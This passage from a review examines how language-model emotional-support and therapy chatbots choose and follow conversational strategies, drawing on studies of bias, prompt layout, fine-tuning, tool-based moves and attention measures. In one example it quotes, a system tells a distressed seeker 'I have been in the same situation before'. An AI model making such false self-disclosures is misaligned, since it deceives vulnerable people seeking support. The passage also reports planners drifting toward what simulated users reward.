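If seven of ten replies ask a question, as the human did, and three reassure, then *c* is 0.7, *e*/log 8 is about 0.29, and the reward is about 1.41. If all ten reassure, the reward is 0, and the model would get a higher reward by trying several other strategies, even wrong ones. The training therefore discourages relying on one strategy mainly when that strategy differs from the human's. A further penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

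On ESConv, the method cut bias (*B*) from 2.22 to 1.12 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.34 to 1.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 scores for matching the human's choice rose from about 8 to 26 for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved F1 scores of about 22 but left more bias, with *B* at 1.79 for Qwen and 1.30 for Llama. Llama had the lowest bias (0.81) when given two examples in its prompt, but its F1 score was then only 12.6. Self-revision reduced bias in both models, contrary to what Kang and colleagues found, so its effect probably depends on how biased the model is initially.

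*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) instead trains models on pairs of better and worse strategy choices for the same turn. It also reports more accurate choices and less bias.

Planners can also be biased, especially if they learn from simulated seekers. In *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four planners with newer models. With a plain prompt, *B* for emotional support was 1.38 for GPT-4.1, 1.54 for Llama-3 70B and 0.73 for Qwen-32B, so all three still had the problem to varying degrees. PPDPP and TRIP, which use reinforcement learning, raised *B* for all three models. With Llama, it reached 1.95 and 2.16 respectively. GDPZero and DPDP, which search through possible continuations, lowered *B* somewhat.

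To find the source of the bias, Huang and colleagues varied which model played the supporter, the seeker and the judge of success. Changing the simulated seeker altered the mix of strategies most. They attribute this to the planner learning to overuse strategies that the simulated seeker responds well to, whether or not those strategies would help a real person. Giving the simulated seekers more varied personalities did not remove the bias and often made it worse. When they added inappropriate strategies to the list, planners increasingly adopted some of them during training, including ones that minimise the seeker's problem.

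### How varied human and model replies are

The *HEART* benchmark also used its 15-strategy classifier to compare the range of strategies in human and model replies. Twelve people, including crowdworkers and clinicians, wrote the human replies.

The models concentrated more than the human helpers did on their most-used strategies, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The standard deviation of the 15 usage rates, which would be zero if every strategy appeared equally often, was between 20.82 and 22.93 percentage points for the four model families and 16.33 for the human replies. The humans also used some strategies much more than others, with a gap of 60 percentage points between their most-used and least-used strategies, compared with 71 to 80 for the models.

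*HEART* interprets the difference as a sign that people adapt better to the situation, but choosing strategies at random would also produce an even spread. The human figure also pools twelve people, so it could look varied even if each person relied on a few strategies, as long as their favourites differed. The models also had a system message telling them to acknowledge feelings, while the people were asked for natural, speech-like replies that respected boundaries. Some of the models' uniformity may therefore come from following their prompt.

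The human replies were more varied, but human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. The evidence that people adapt better comes mainly from only 20 conversations with angry or resistant seekers. In those conversations, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving they used elsewhere.

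### Ten therapeutic moves

The most detailed comparison uses therapists instead of peer supporters. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical psychologists to define ten strategies, called *moves*, based on the MULTI-60, a 60-item questionnaire that describes what therapists do across different schools of therapy. They label a turn by its purpose rather than its grammar, so the question "What evidence supports that idea?" is a challenge if the therapist is testing a belief.

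| Move | What the therapist does | Psychologists' agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks for information or explores meaning | 0.710 |
| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates, normalises or paraphrases | 0.652 |
| Skill building | Teaches or practises a skill during the session | 0.592 |
| Action planning | Agrees a concrete next step | 0.590 |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how a symptom or treatment works | 0.584 |
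| Goal setting | Decides what to work on | 0.578 |
| Interpretation | Suggests a cause or pattern the client has not named | 0.454 |
| Challenge | Tests a belief or points out a discrepancy | 0.335 |
| Process alignment | Checks or repairs how therapy is going | 0.329 |
| Support change | Strengthens hope, confidence or motivation | 0.185 |

Five licensed psychologists who had not helped to design the list labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 transcripts of human sessions, along with turns from synthetic transcripts. A turn could have several labels, so the researchers counted overlapping sets as partial agreement. If one psychologist chose inquiry and another chose both inquiry and shared understanding, they counted as half in agreement because they shared one of the two labels. On the human transcripts, the average alpha between pairs of psychologists was 0.627, which indicates moderate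 agreement.

Baldo and colleagues then built a strategy classifier by giving a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the full coding manual. The classifier labels each turn five times and keeps the most common label. Its average alpha with the psychologists was 0.644, about the same as their agreement with one another. That is enough to compare how often the common strategies occur, but figures for "challenge", "support change" and "process alignment" are much less reliable, because the psychologists often disagreed about them.

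### Replies inside human sessions and sessions led by a model

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2 in two settings. In the first, a model read a human session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. The researchers added the real therapist's turn to the transcript before the model wrote the following one. This allows a direct comparison between model and therapist at each turn, but the model is always continuing a session led by a human.

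In the second setting, the model led a whole session with a simulated client. Baldo and colleagues created 40 fictional clients with problems like those in the human transcripts, and a second language model played them. The researchers instructed this second model to send at least 40 messages, raise at least four topics and question the therapist's suggestions. The table gives the share of turns containing each move, averaged over the three models. A turn may contain several moves, so it can count in more than one row.

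| Move | Human therapists | Models inside human sessions | Models leading sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Shared understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Skill building | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Action planning | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Challenge | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Interpretation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Goal setting | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
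| Process alignment | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Support change | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

When replying within human therapy sessions, the models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists. In one example, a client says a recent divorce has left them depressed and anxious. The therapist proposes focusing on the depression, but 14 of 16 model replies only ask for more details, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

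Two features of the study probably exaggerate the difference. The human sessions were spoken, and the coding manual counts brief signals of listening such as "mm-hm" as shared understanding. Therapists make these sounds constantly, but a chatbot has little reason to type them. The models were also prompted to write at most two sentences, do only one thing per turn and treat a single question as enough, which rules out the common combination of a reflection followed by a question. The prompt can't fully explain the difference, because models asked fewer questions under the same rules when they led the sessions.

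The models depended heavily on the human therapist for skill building. When replying within transcripts of human sessions, they did it nearly as often as the therapists, but when they led the session, they almost never did. Baldo and colleagues explain that teaching a skill usually takes several turns, and that a model will continue an exercise a therapist has started but will not start one itself. In one session, the client agrees to return to the problem of setting pay rates, and the therapist begins an exercise in which the client imagines announcing them. Of 18 model replies at that same point, 16 only ask questions. A developer who tested a chatbot only within human transcripts could easily conclude, wrongly, that it can lead such an exercise.

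Models leading sessions also offered far more interpretations than the therapists and returned to action planning more persistently. One human therapist planned an action, explored other material for about 55 turns, and then planned again near the end of the session. One GLM session had five planning turns between 53% and 69% of the way through.

The shift from asking to reflecting in the sessions that models led may be partly due to how simulated clients talk. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that human counsellors also behave differently with a simulated client. They used factual reflections in 36.4% of cases, compared with 26.1% when a person played the client, and structured the conversation less (12.2% compared with 23.2%).

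The excess of questions is also the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found in GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which rarely chose to ask anything. The two studies used different methods, so this does not necessarily mean that models have gone from rarely asking questions to asking too many. Kang and colleagues asked models to pick a strategy from a list and compared them with crowdworkers who typed their messages. Baldo and colleagues labelled the text of replies to a very different prompt and compared them with therapists who were speaking. A developer cannot assume that every model overuses the same strategy, and would have to measure which strategies their own model uses with the prompt they plan to use.

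### Turning each move into a tool

Baldo and colleagues tried to bring the models closer to the therapists without further training. Current models can use *tools*, which are functions they call by writing a structured request. A program runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before continuing. Tools usually do something practical, such as searching the web, but here each one represents a move. The method works as follows:

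1. The model receives eleven tools, one for each move and one for turns that need none, such as greetings. Each tool's description explains when to use the move and when another would fit better.
2. The system message requires the model to call at least one tool before every reply.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in a short field. For shared understanding, it summarises what the client has expressed.
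4. The program returns fixed guidance on carrying out the move. For inquiry, the guidance includes asking one question at a time and starting from a specific moment.
5. The model writes its reply to the client.

For comparison, the researchers put the same list of moves and descriptions in the system message, without the tools. They measured the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's distribution of moves and the therapists'.

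| Model | No list | List in system message | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

The tools roughly halved the average gap, while the list in the system message barely changed it. The benefit varied between models. GPT's gap shrank by more than three quarters, but Claude's shrank by only about a fifth.

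It is unclear which part of the method made the difference. The tools force the model to commit to a move, make it write something about that move, and give it guidance immediately before the reply. The system message contained the descriptions, but Baldo and colleagues do not mention adding a compulsory choice or the tools' guidance. A fairer test would be to have the model name its move first and then give it the same guidance as ordinary text.

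Most of the improvement in human sessions came from replacing questions with reflections. Inquiry fell from 64.4% to 44.1% of turns, and shared understanding rose from 18.2% to 36.4%. Psychoeducation rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%. The improvement was much smaller when models led the sessions, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Inquiry fell only from 46.0% to 43.2%, and skill building rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, still far below the therapists' rate.

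A model can match the overall rates without making each move at the right time, so the researchers also checked individual turns. They sampled four replies and asked whether at least one matched the psychologists' labels for the real therapist's turn. The tools raised the success rate from 55% to 63% when counting only labels that at least three of the five psychologists had chosen, and from 66% to 73% when counting any label that at least one had chosen. A list in the system message gave results in between.

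These figures overstate how often a deployed chatbot would match the therapists, because it sends one reply, not the best of four. Matching is also easier than it looks, because therapists showed shared understanding in more than half of their turns. If any shared label counts as a match, a program that used reflection in every reply would probably match them more than half the time on its first attempt.

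The results also do not show that the models would help people more. Baldo and colleagues aimed to describe what therapists and models do, without judging which is better, and they did not measure client outcomes. The therapists' mix of moves is also a narrow standard because it comes from a few cognitive and behavioural therapy sessions, some of which may have been demonstrations for trainees. All eight authors are affiliated with Sword Health, a health company, so an independent test of the method would be valuable.

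For a developer with a planned strategy, the main limitation is that the model still chooses which move to make at each turn. The tools only shift its overall mix of moves towards that of human therapists. The published results also do not show how often a reply carried out the move whose tool the model had called, which a measure of adherence would need. A developer could adapt the method by offering only the tool that the plan requires at each turn, but Baldo and colleagues did not test this.

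## Experiments with prompts and fine-tuning

To find out how well a model follows a strategy that someone else picked, researchers have to assign the strategy and then check the reply, because the moves a model makes on its own don't show this. Madani and colleagues ran the main controlled experiment of this kind in 2024 on Llama 2 and Llama 3, two families of models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Both are now several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to current models. The differences between conditions are still useful because they separate the effect of the prompt's layout from the effect of training.

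### One reply under a random strategy

For each test, the researchers cut a real ESConv conversation just after a message from the seeker, at a random point between the 5th and 23rd turns, and had the model write the supporter's next message. They avoided the start and end of conversations because some requests would be absurd there, such as asking for collaborative planning with someone who is saying goodbye.

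The researchers drew the strategy at random from the list of 15 and put its name and definition in the prompt. The strategy classifier then labeled the strategy in the reply, which counted as correct if the label matched the assigned strategy. The test used 100 conversations that were not in the fine-tuned models' training data.

Random assignment makes the scores easier to interpret. If the researchers had assigned the strategy that the human supporter used, a model that ignored the instruction but answered sensibly would often have matched it by accident. With random assignment, a model that ignores the instruction scores about 1 in 15, or 6.7%, whatever it writes. If a model follows the instruction in a share *f* of its replies and ignores it in the rest, its expected score is

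score = *f* + (1 − *f*)/15.

The smallest Llama 2 model scored 14.4% with the standard prompt, which means it followed the instruction only about 8% of the time, assuming the classifier makes no mistakes.

The drawback of random instructions is that many are awkward. A model may be told to make chit chat just after a seeker has described a painful argument, and one with good judgement might resist. The same model would probably follow a sensible plan more often.

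The experiment also tests only one steered reply at a time, and human supporters wrote the earlier supporter messages in each conversation. In a deployed chatbot, the model would have written those messages itself, using whatever strategies the plan called for at the time.

### Seven ways to lay out the prompt

In the standard layout, the system message contains the instructions and the whole conversation follows as chat turns. Madani and colleagues built six alternatives by moving older messages out of the chat part and into the system message as ordinary text. They left the 1, 3 or 5 most recent messages in the chat part, and placed the older ones either before or after the instructions. For a conversation of nine messages, ending with the seeker's latest, the layouts look like this:

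```
Layout       System message                     Chat part
Standard     INSTRUCTIONS                       1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
5-before     1 2 3 4 INSTRUCTIONS               5 6 7 8 9
5-after      INSTRUCTIONS 1 2 3 4               5 6 7 8 9
3-before     1 2 3 4 5 6 INSTRUCTIONS           7 8 9
3-after      INSTRUCTIONS 1 2 3 4 5 6           7 8 9
1-before     1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 INSTRUCTIONS       9
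1-after      INSTRUCTIONS 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8       9
```

The table gives the share of replies that matched the assigned strategy.

| Layout | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.4% | 59.4% |
| 5-before | 17.8% | 65.8% |
| 5-after | 20.2% | 73.6% |
| 3-before | 29.4% | 71.1% |
| 3-after | 29.5% | 79.8% |
| 1-before | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| 1-after | 71.5% | 82.1% |
| Standard, after fine-tuning | 93.3% | 94.0% |

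With the standard prompt, Llama 2 scored only about twice as high as it would have by ignoring the strategy. Llama 3 did much better with the same prompt, but still failed to follow the strategy about four times in ten.

Fine-tuning produced the highest scores, but changing the prompt's layout achieved most of the same improvement without retraining the model. For Llama 2, the fine-tuned model scored 79 percentage points higher than the standard prompt, and the best layout gained 62 of those points. For Llama 3, it gained 23 of 35. (The paper's text gives the total gain for Llama 3 as 37.6%, but the scores in its table differ by 34.6 points.) The researchers did not combine the two methods, so it is unclear whether a better layout would also improve a fine-tuned model.

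### Why moving the history helped

The "after" layouts scored higher than the "before" layouts in five of the six comparisons, although one of those differences was only 0.1 points. This suggests that the distance between the instructions and the reply is not the main problem. If it were, the "before" layouts should have done best, since they bring the instructions closer to the reply.

The standard layout and 1-after both contain the instructions, the older messages and the latest message, in that order. The main difference is that the standard layout presents the older messages as chat turns, while 1-after presents them as text inside the system message. Switching to 1-after raised Llama 2's score from 14.4% to 71.5% and Llama 3's from 59.4% to 82.1%, so distance can't be the main reason.

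Imitation seems more likely to me than distance on these numbers, though nobody has tested it directly.

 

When a chat model writes the next assistant turn, the earlier assistant turns serve as examples of how the assistant talks. In the experiment, crowdworkers had written those turns while using other strategies, so a model that imitated them would drift from its instructions. This explanation fits the drop in Llama 2's accuracy from above 70% when the chat part has one message, which is never the supporter's, to below 30% when it has three, which usually include one from the supporter. Researchers could test the idea by keeping the standard layout but rewriting the supporter's earlier messages to use the assigned strategy. If imitation is the cause, adherence should recover.

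In the 2025 workshop version of the study, Madani and colleagues tried the same layouts on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. They generated 1,352 replies per layout with each of the two smaller models and 462 with the largest. At all three sizes, the 1-before layout drew the most attention to the strategy, and layouts that drew more attention also produced replies whose strategy was easier to guess. The layout therefore seems to have affected the largest model much as it affected the smaller ones, although how easily a strategy can be guessed is weaker evidence than the adherence scores above.

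One published example shows how the layout changed a reply from the 70-billion-parameter model. The seeker and their girlfriend have grown distant, and the seeker is scared that talking about it will end the relationship. The assigned strategy is to provide different perspectives. The model mainly warns that avoiding the conversation could make things worse when given the layout that drew the least attention to the strategy, but suggests seeing the distance as "an opportunity for growth and self-reflection" when given the layout that drew the most.

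The second reply follows the strategy more closely but is arguably worse. It treats emotional distance as time apart, recommends hobbies, and looks forward to the couple's reunion, though they have not separated. It also does not address the fear the seeker has just expressed.

### Longer conversations

With the standard prompt, adherence to the planned strategy fell as the cut came later in the conversation. Among the alternative layouts, adherence declined least with 1-before. The fine-tuned models stayed accurate throughout.

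A later cut changes the stage of the conversation as well as the length of the prompt. By the 20th turn, a seeker may have explained the problem fully and started to feel better, which leaves less to clarify or validate and may make some strategies harder to carry out. However, the researchers tested every layout on the same conversations, so the stage can't explain why adherence to the planned strategy fell so much more with the standard prompt than with 1-before.

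Imitation would also produce this pattern. In the standard layout, each exchange adds another supporter message to the chat part, and so another example of a reply that does not use the assigned strategy. In 1-before, the chat part never contains more than the seeker's latest message, however long the conversation gets.

The longest conversations in this test had only 23 turns before the reply. Some people exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot, and the test did not measure adherence in conversations that long.

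### Fine-tuning on synthetic replies

To fine-tune a model to follow 15 strategies, the researchers needed many replies that used them. ESConv has only one human reply at each point, labelled with a broader category, so they had Llama-2-13B write new replies using the 1-before layout, which had drawn the most attention to the strategy. At each cut, each strategy had a 30% chance of being selected, so the same message received an average of 4.5 different replies.

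The resulting dataset, the extended ESConv, contains 41,822 replies across 1,297 conversations. The researchers used 36,923 of these replies, from 1,147 conversations, as training examples. They removed stray text such as "Here is a response:" and any label naming the strategy, but kept replies that failed to follow the strategy.

Llama-2-13B wrote the replies under the 1-before layout, but the training examples presented the conversations in the standard layout. The smaller, fine-tuned models thus learned to write the same kind of reply from a standard prompt. This is convenient for developers because chat software normally uses the standard layout.

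Training adjusted the models to make the example replies more probable. If *x* is the conversation, *s* the strategy and its definition, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the tokens of the reply, the training procedure reduces the loss

*L* = −Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

The sum covers only the last reply. Training on whole conversations would also have rewarded the model for reproducing the crowdworkers' earlier messages, which had nothing to do with the strategy in the system message. The model might then have learned to ignore the instruction most of the time. Leaving those messages out of the loss avoids this, and the model can still read them.

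The training itself was modest. With LoRA, the researchers needed one A100 graphics processor and five passes through the data.

### A classifier trained on the same replies

The main objection to the scores of 93.3% and 94.0% is that the strategy classifier was trained on the same collection of synthetic replies as the fine-tuned models. This can inflate the models' scores in two ways.

The first is shared wording, as in the collaborative planning reply quoted earlier. In another published comparison, where the assigned strategy is affirmation, the fine-tuned Llama 3 tells a seeker who has trouble opening up to friends that "you've shown incredible strength and courage in reaching out for support". This closely follows an example sentence in the prompt. The ordinary Llama 3 affirms the seeker in different words: "It takes a lot of courage to be vulnerable". Formatting may also reveal which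 model is fine-tuned, because both of the fine-tuned replies that Madani and colleagues print are entirely in lower case, while the ordinary model's replies use capitals.

Shared mistakes are harder to spot. If Llama-2-13B often responded to "share information" with general coping tips, the fine-tuned models would learn to do the same, and the classifier would count their replies as correct.

The objection does not affect every comparison equally:

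- The gap between fine-tuned and ordinary models is the most exposed, because only the fine-tuned models learned from the classifier's training material.
- The 76.5% for Llama-2-7B under 1-before may also be somewhat inflated, since a larger model from the same family wrote the classifier's training replies under that layout. But 1-after scored almost as well, and Llama 3 also improved greatly, so most of the benefit of rearranging the prompt is probably real.
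- Llama 3's lead of 45 points over Llama 2 under the standard prompt is fairly safe. If the classifier favours Llama 2's phrasing, it would tend to understate that lead.

The classifier also limits how finely the best models can be compared. The researchers who checked it rejected 6.4% of its labels, and the fine-tuned models did not follow the assigned strategy in 6.0% and 6.7% of replies. Many of those apparent failures could be classifier errors, so the difference between the two models means very little.

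Human comparisons answer part of the objection because they do not use the classifier. Two of the researchers compared pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, and the fine-tuned version won 79% of its comparisons, so the improvement is unlikely to come entirely from shared wording. However, some of those comparisons were with the standard layout and 3-before, which scored only 14.4% and 29.4% with the classifier. Wins over these two do not show that fine-tuning improves on 1-before, and the researchers do not report that comparison separately.

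The raters also read the strategy's definition, with its example sentences, just before they read the replies. They may have found replies that echoed those sentences especially faithful to the strategy, and the classifier may have had the same bias. For Llama 3, the only comparison that didn't use the classifier came from GPT-4o rather than human raters.

### ESCA and its prompt generator

Later systems have tried to improve how a model expresses a strategy as well as how it chooses one. Li, Luo and colleagues, in *ESCA*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that a plain instruction often produces weak expression of the strategy and little supportive content. Their system leaves Llama-2-7B unchanged and adds two trained components, a *strategy planner* and a *prompt generator*. It works as follows:

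1. Llama 2 reads the conversation and rates the seeker's emotional intensity, trust in the supporter, readiness to change and current behaviour, such as asking a question or stating a feeling.
2. The planner, a small model based on RoBERTa, combines these ratings with the conversation and selects one of ESConv's eight strategies.
3. The system turns the strategy into an instruction and looks up related material. For suggestions, this comes from a collection of counselling questions and answers. For reassurance, it comes from a collection of empathetic replies.
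4. The prompt generator converts the instruction, the material and the conversation into a *soft prompt*.
5. Llama 2 reads the soft prompt and the conversation, then writes the reply.

A language model converts every token it reads into a list of numbers. A soft prompt supplies such lists directly instead of words. Because training can adjust the numbers gradually, the prompt generator can find inputs that steer the model better than any sentence a developer would write. However, nobody can read a soft prompt to learn how it will steer the model.

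Li and colleagues first trained the generator to make the human replies in ESConv more probable. They then used reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated seeker to directly improve adherence to the strategy. A critic model scored each reply 1 if it carried out the strategy well, 0.5 if it did so poorly and 0 if it did not follow the strategy.

It is surprising, then, that the evaluation does not include an adherence score. Li and colleagues report similarity to human replies, variety of wording, human preferences, and a success rate. The success rate is the share of simulated conversations in which a model judged that the goal had been reached within ten turns. They also removed components one at a time from the version without reinforcement learning to see what each contributed.

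| Version of ESCA | Success rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.4% | 17.87 |
| No reinforcement learning | 44.6% | 17.74 |
| No reinforcement learning or retrieved material | 40.3% | 17.29 |
| No reinforcement learning or ratings of the seeker | 37.3% | 17.53 |
| No reinforcement learning or prompt generator | 32.3% | 13.54 |

Removing the prompt generator lowered the success rate the most, by 12.3 points. This supports the idea that expressing a strategy matters at least as much as choosing it, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Without the generator, Llama 2 had no training on emotional support, and the researchers pasted the retrieved material straight into its prompt. They report that its replies became long and unfocused. A short, plain instruction without that material would have been a better baseline, but the table doesn't include one.

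Reinforcement learning, the stage that rewarded adherence, added only 2.8 points. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 130 conversations, which would make the gain about four conversations. Llama-3.3-70B played the seeker, scored adherence during training and judged success at the end, so the system may have partly learned what that model responds to. The gain might shrink with a different judge.

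Human raters slightly preferred ESCA's replies to those of an earlier system, D2RCU (50% to 44%). They judged qualities such as how comforting a reply was and how useful its suggestions were, not whether it carried out its strategy. In one published example, ESCA replies to a seeker who is about to lose their job with "I have been in the same situation before", the same kind of false self-disclosure that the 2021 chatbots produced.

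### When reasoning and reply come apart

Zhang and colleagues checked whether replies followed the chosen strategy. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning before each reply. The model describes the seeker's emotional state, infers what the supporter should try to achieve, selects a strategy and then responds. The researchers scored each step against the one before it in 100 cases. The first three steps scored relatively high, but the reply scored lower because it sometimes did not fit the strategy the model had just named.

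They suggest this may happen because the model has trouble applying a strategy or because it learned from mislabeled ESConv messages. The second explanation is plausible because those labels record only what the crowdworkers intended. The synthetic replies in the extended ESConv have a similar weakness, since nobody removed the failures.

Long reasoning may also have been a problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the full reasoning chain performed worse than direct generation on some measures, and suspected that the model was learning too little from the end of each long example. They added training examples containing only the strategy and the reply. The average rank among five versions, where 1 is best, improved from 3.29 to 2.60 for empathy and from 3.30 to 2.37 for informativeness. They do not report whether adherence also improved.

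### Tests on newer models

Few studies have directly tested assigned strategies on newer models. The closest is *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people identify and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It compares two ways of writing a counsellor's next message. In one, the model replied directly. In the other, a first step predicted one of eight strategies, such as listening, guidance or cognitive reframing, and a second step wrote the reply using that strategy's definition. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference reply.

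| Model | Direct reply | Reply with a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 23.0 | 23.6 |

Every model's responses were closer to the references when it had a strategy, but the references were synthetic. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them and labelled their strategies, which probably helps explain why it scored highest among the models without fine-tuning. A model can score well by sounding like the source of the data, a problem similar to the one with Madani and colleagues' classifier. Fine-tuning on these conversations raised scores far more than adding a strategy did, and once a model had learned the style, the strategy added only about one point.

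The scores also reflect both the choice of strategy and how well the reply carried it out, since each reply used a predicted strategy. Wang and colleagues' examples are more informative about adherence. In one, a model without a strategy produces a single message with questions about what evidence supports a belief and how the client might reframe it. With "guidance" selected, the message contains only questions about the reasoning behind the client's feelings. The instruction narrowed the reply to a single task, as it should, but one example does not show how often this happens.

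Other recent results are not evidence of adherence, though they are easy to mistake for it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, report 65.1% strategy accuracy on ESConv, which is how often their system predicted the dataset's strategy label. It does not measure whether the replies carried out those strategies. Baldo and colleagues found that listing moves in the system message had little effect on three newer models, but the models were free to choose among the moves.

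None of these studies assigns strategies at random to a current model and checks the replies. Newer models would almost certainly do better than Llama 2, since Llama 3 scored 45 points higher with the same prompt. It is less clear whether newer models still drift in long conversations, or whether moving the history out of the chat part still helps. Repeating the experiment would take little work, since it needs only the standard layout, 1-before and 1-after, and people to label the replies without seeing the assigned strategy.

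The gap also matters for research on planning, because planning systems often assume that the model follows the assigned strategy. *Chain of Strategy Optimization*, for example, gives GPT-4o-mini a predefined strategy, has it write the supporter's reply, and uses the resulting scores to judge which strategies work. If the model is assigned a question but offers reassurance, the search attributes the effect of the reassurance to the question. A planner trained on such scores would learn the wrong rule for when to ask questions.

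## Evidence from inside the model: attention and activations

A score based on the text of a reply can show that a chatbot ignored its strategy, but not what went wrong inside the model. Madani and colleagues suspected that the replies drew too little on the words stating the strategy, and devised a measure to check. Other researchers have altered a model's internal calculations while it writes, either by raising its attention to an instruction or by pushing its internal state towards a certain kind of reply. These interventions are better evidence about causes than measurements alone, because they change only one part of the calculation and keep the prompt the same.

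### Strategy Relevant Attention

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing several attention *heads* that work in parallel. Every head assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it calculates 1,024 sets of weights for each new token. *Strategy Relevant Attention* (SRA) averages the weights that link the reply to the strategy tokens. For a model with *M* layers and *H* heads per layer, a reply of *R* tokens and a strategy description of *K* tokens,

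SRA = (1 / *MHRK*) × Σₘ Σₕ Σᵣ Σₖ *A*(*m*, *h*, *r*, *k*),

where *A*(*m*, *h*, *r*, *k*) is the weight on strategy token *k* when the model produces reply token *r*, in head *h* of layer *m*. (The published formula divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K*, which matters little for a definition of normal length.)

Suppose the strategy tokens are "reflective" and "statement", and the reply so far is "It sounds". After averaging over layers and heads, the weights might be:

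| Reply token | Weight on "reflective" | Weight on "statement" |
|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "sounds" | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The four weights add up to 0.10, so the SRA is 0.10/4 = 0.025.

Real values are much smaller, and Madani and colleagues report their logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, as their size suggests, Llama 2's log-SRA of −7.294 with the standard prompt corresponds to an average weight of about 0.0007. The prompt layout with the highest log-SRA reached −6.112, or about 0.0022. If the strategy's name and definition took up 60 tokens, their combined share of attention would be about 4% with the standard prompt and 13% with that layout.

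### How well attention predicts adherence

Across the prompt layouts and the fine-tuned model, SRA correlated with the strategy classifier's accuracy scores at 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.8 for Llama 3. Two raters who compared pairs of replies also tended to favour the reply with the higher SRA, and their scores correlated with the difference in SRA at 0.80 and 0.82.

Fine-tuning more than tripled Llama 2's SRA under the standard prompt, although the training rewarded only the wording of the replies. The model's attention to strategies therefore increased along with its ability to follow them.

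The two classifier correlations are uncertain because each appears to rest on only eight points, one for each of the seven layouts and one for the fine-tuned model. With eight independent points, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.8 and roughly 0.70 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.94.

SRA is also a poor guide for choosing between similar prompts, which is the use developers would most want it for. The table compares Llama 3's log-SRA with its adherence scores for layouts that put the older messages before or after the instructions.

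| Layout | Log-SRA | Replies that followed the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 5-before | −6.607 | 65.8% |
| 5-after | −6.711 | 73.6% |
| 3-before | −6.337 | 71.1% |
| 3-after | −6.549 | 79.8% |
| 1-before | −5.758 | 81.1% |
| 1-after | −6.082 | 82.1% |
| Standard, after fine-tuning | −5.760 | 94.0% |

In all three pairs, the strategy received more attention in the "before" layout, but responses followed it less often, though only by one point in the last pair. On Llama 2, SRA correctly indicated the better layout in two pairs, and the third was nearly a tie.

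SRA also fails to explain the fine-tuned models' adherence. On Llama 3, the fine-tuned model and 1-before have almost identical SRA, but their adherence differs by 13 points. On Llama 2, the same two models have log-SRA values of −6.126 and −6.112, but adherence of 93.3% and 76.5%. The classifier probably overstates the fine-tuned models' adherence, so the true gaps may be smaller, but the SRA values give no reason to expect any gap.

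In the workshop version of their paper, Madani and colleagues limit the claim to models with identical parameters, which rules out comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, or Llama 2 with Llama 3. The second exclusion is justified because Llama 3 with the standard prompt has a lower SRA than Llama 2 with 5-before, but follows the strategy more than three times as often.

The co-authors who did the rating compared layouts with very different SRA, which inflates the raters' correlations (0.80 and 0.82). These correlations may show little more than that 1-before beats the standard prompt. It is also unclear which ratings they are based on. Both versions of the paper report the same values, but one describes 150 pairs that include the fine-tuned model, and the other compares only three prompt layouts.

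A better test would keep the layout fixed and check whether, among replies to the same prompt, those with higher SRA follow their strategy more often. Neither version reports such a test.

### Longer conversations and the arithmetic of attention

With the standard prompt, SRA fell as conversations got longer, which Madani and colleagues interpret as the model losing track of the strategy. Some of the fall occurs because attention is divided among more tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, each token would get 0.001 with 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 with 2,000. That halving lowers log-SRA by 0.69, more than half the difference between the standard prompt and the best layout on Llama 2.

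Multiplying SRA by the number of tokens in the prompt would correct for this. A result of 1 would then mean that the strategy tokens get an even share of attention, however long the conversation. But prompt length does not explain the differences between layouts, because all seven contain nearly the same text, arranged differently.

### What an attention weight leaves out

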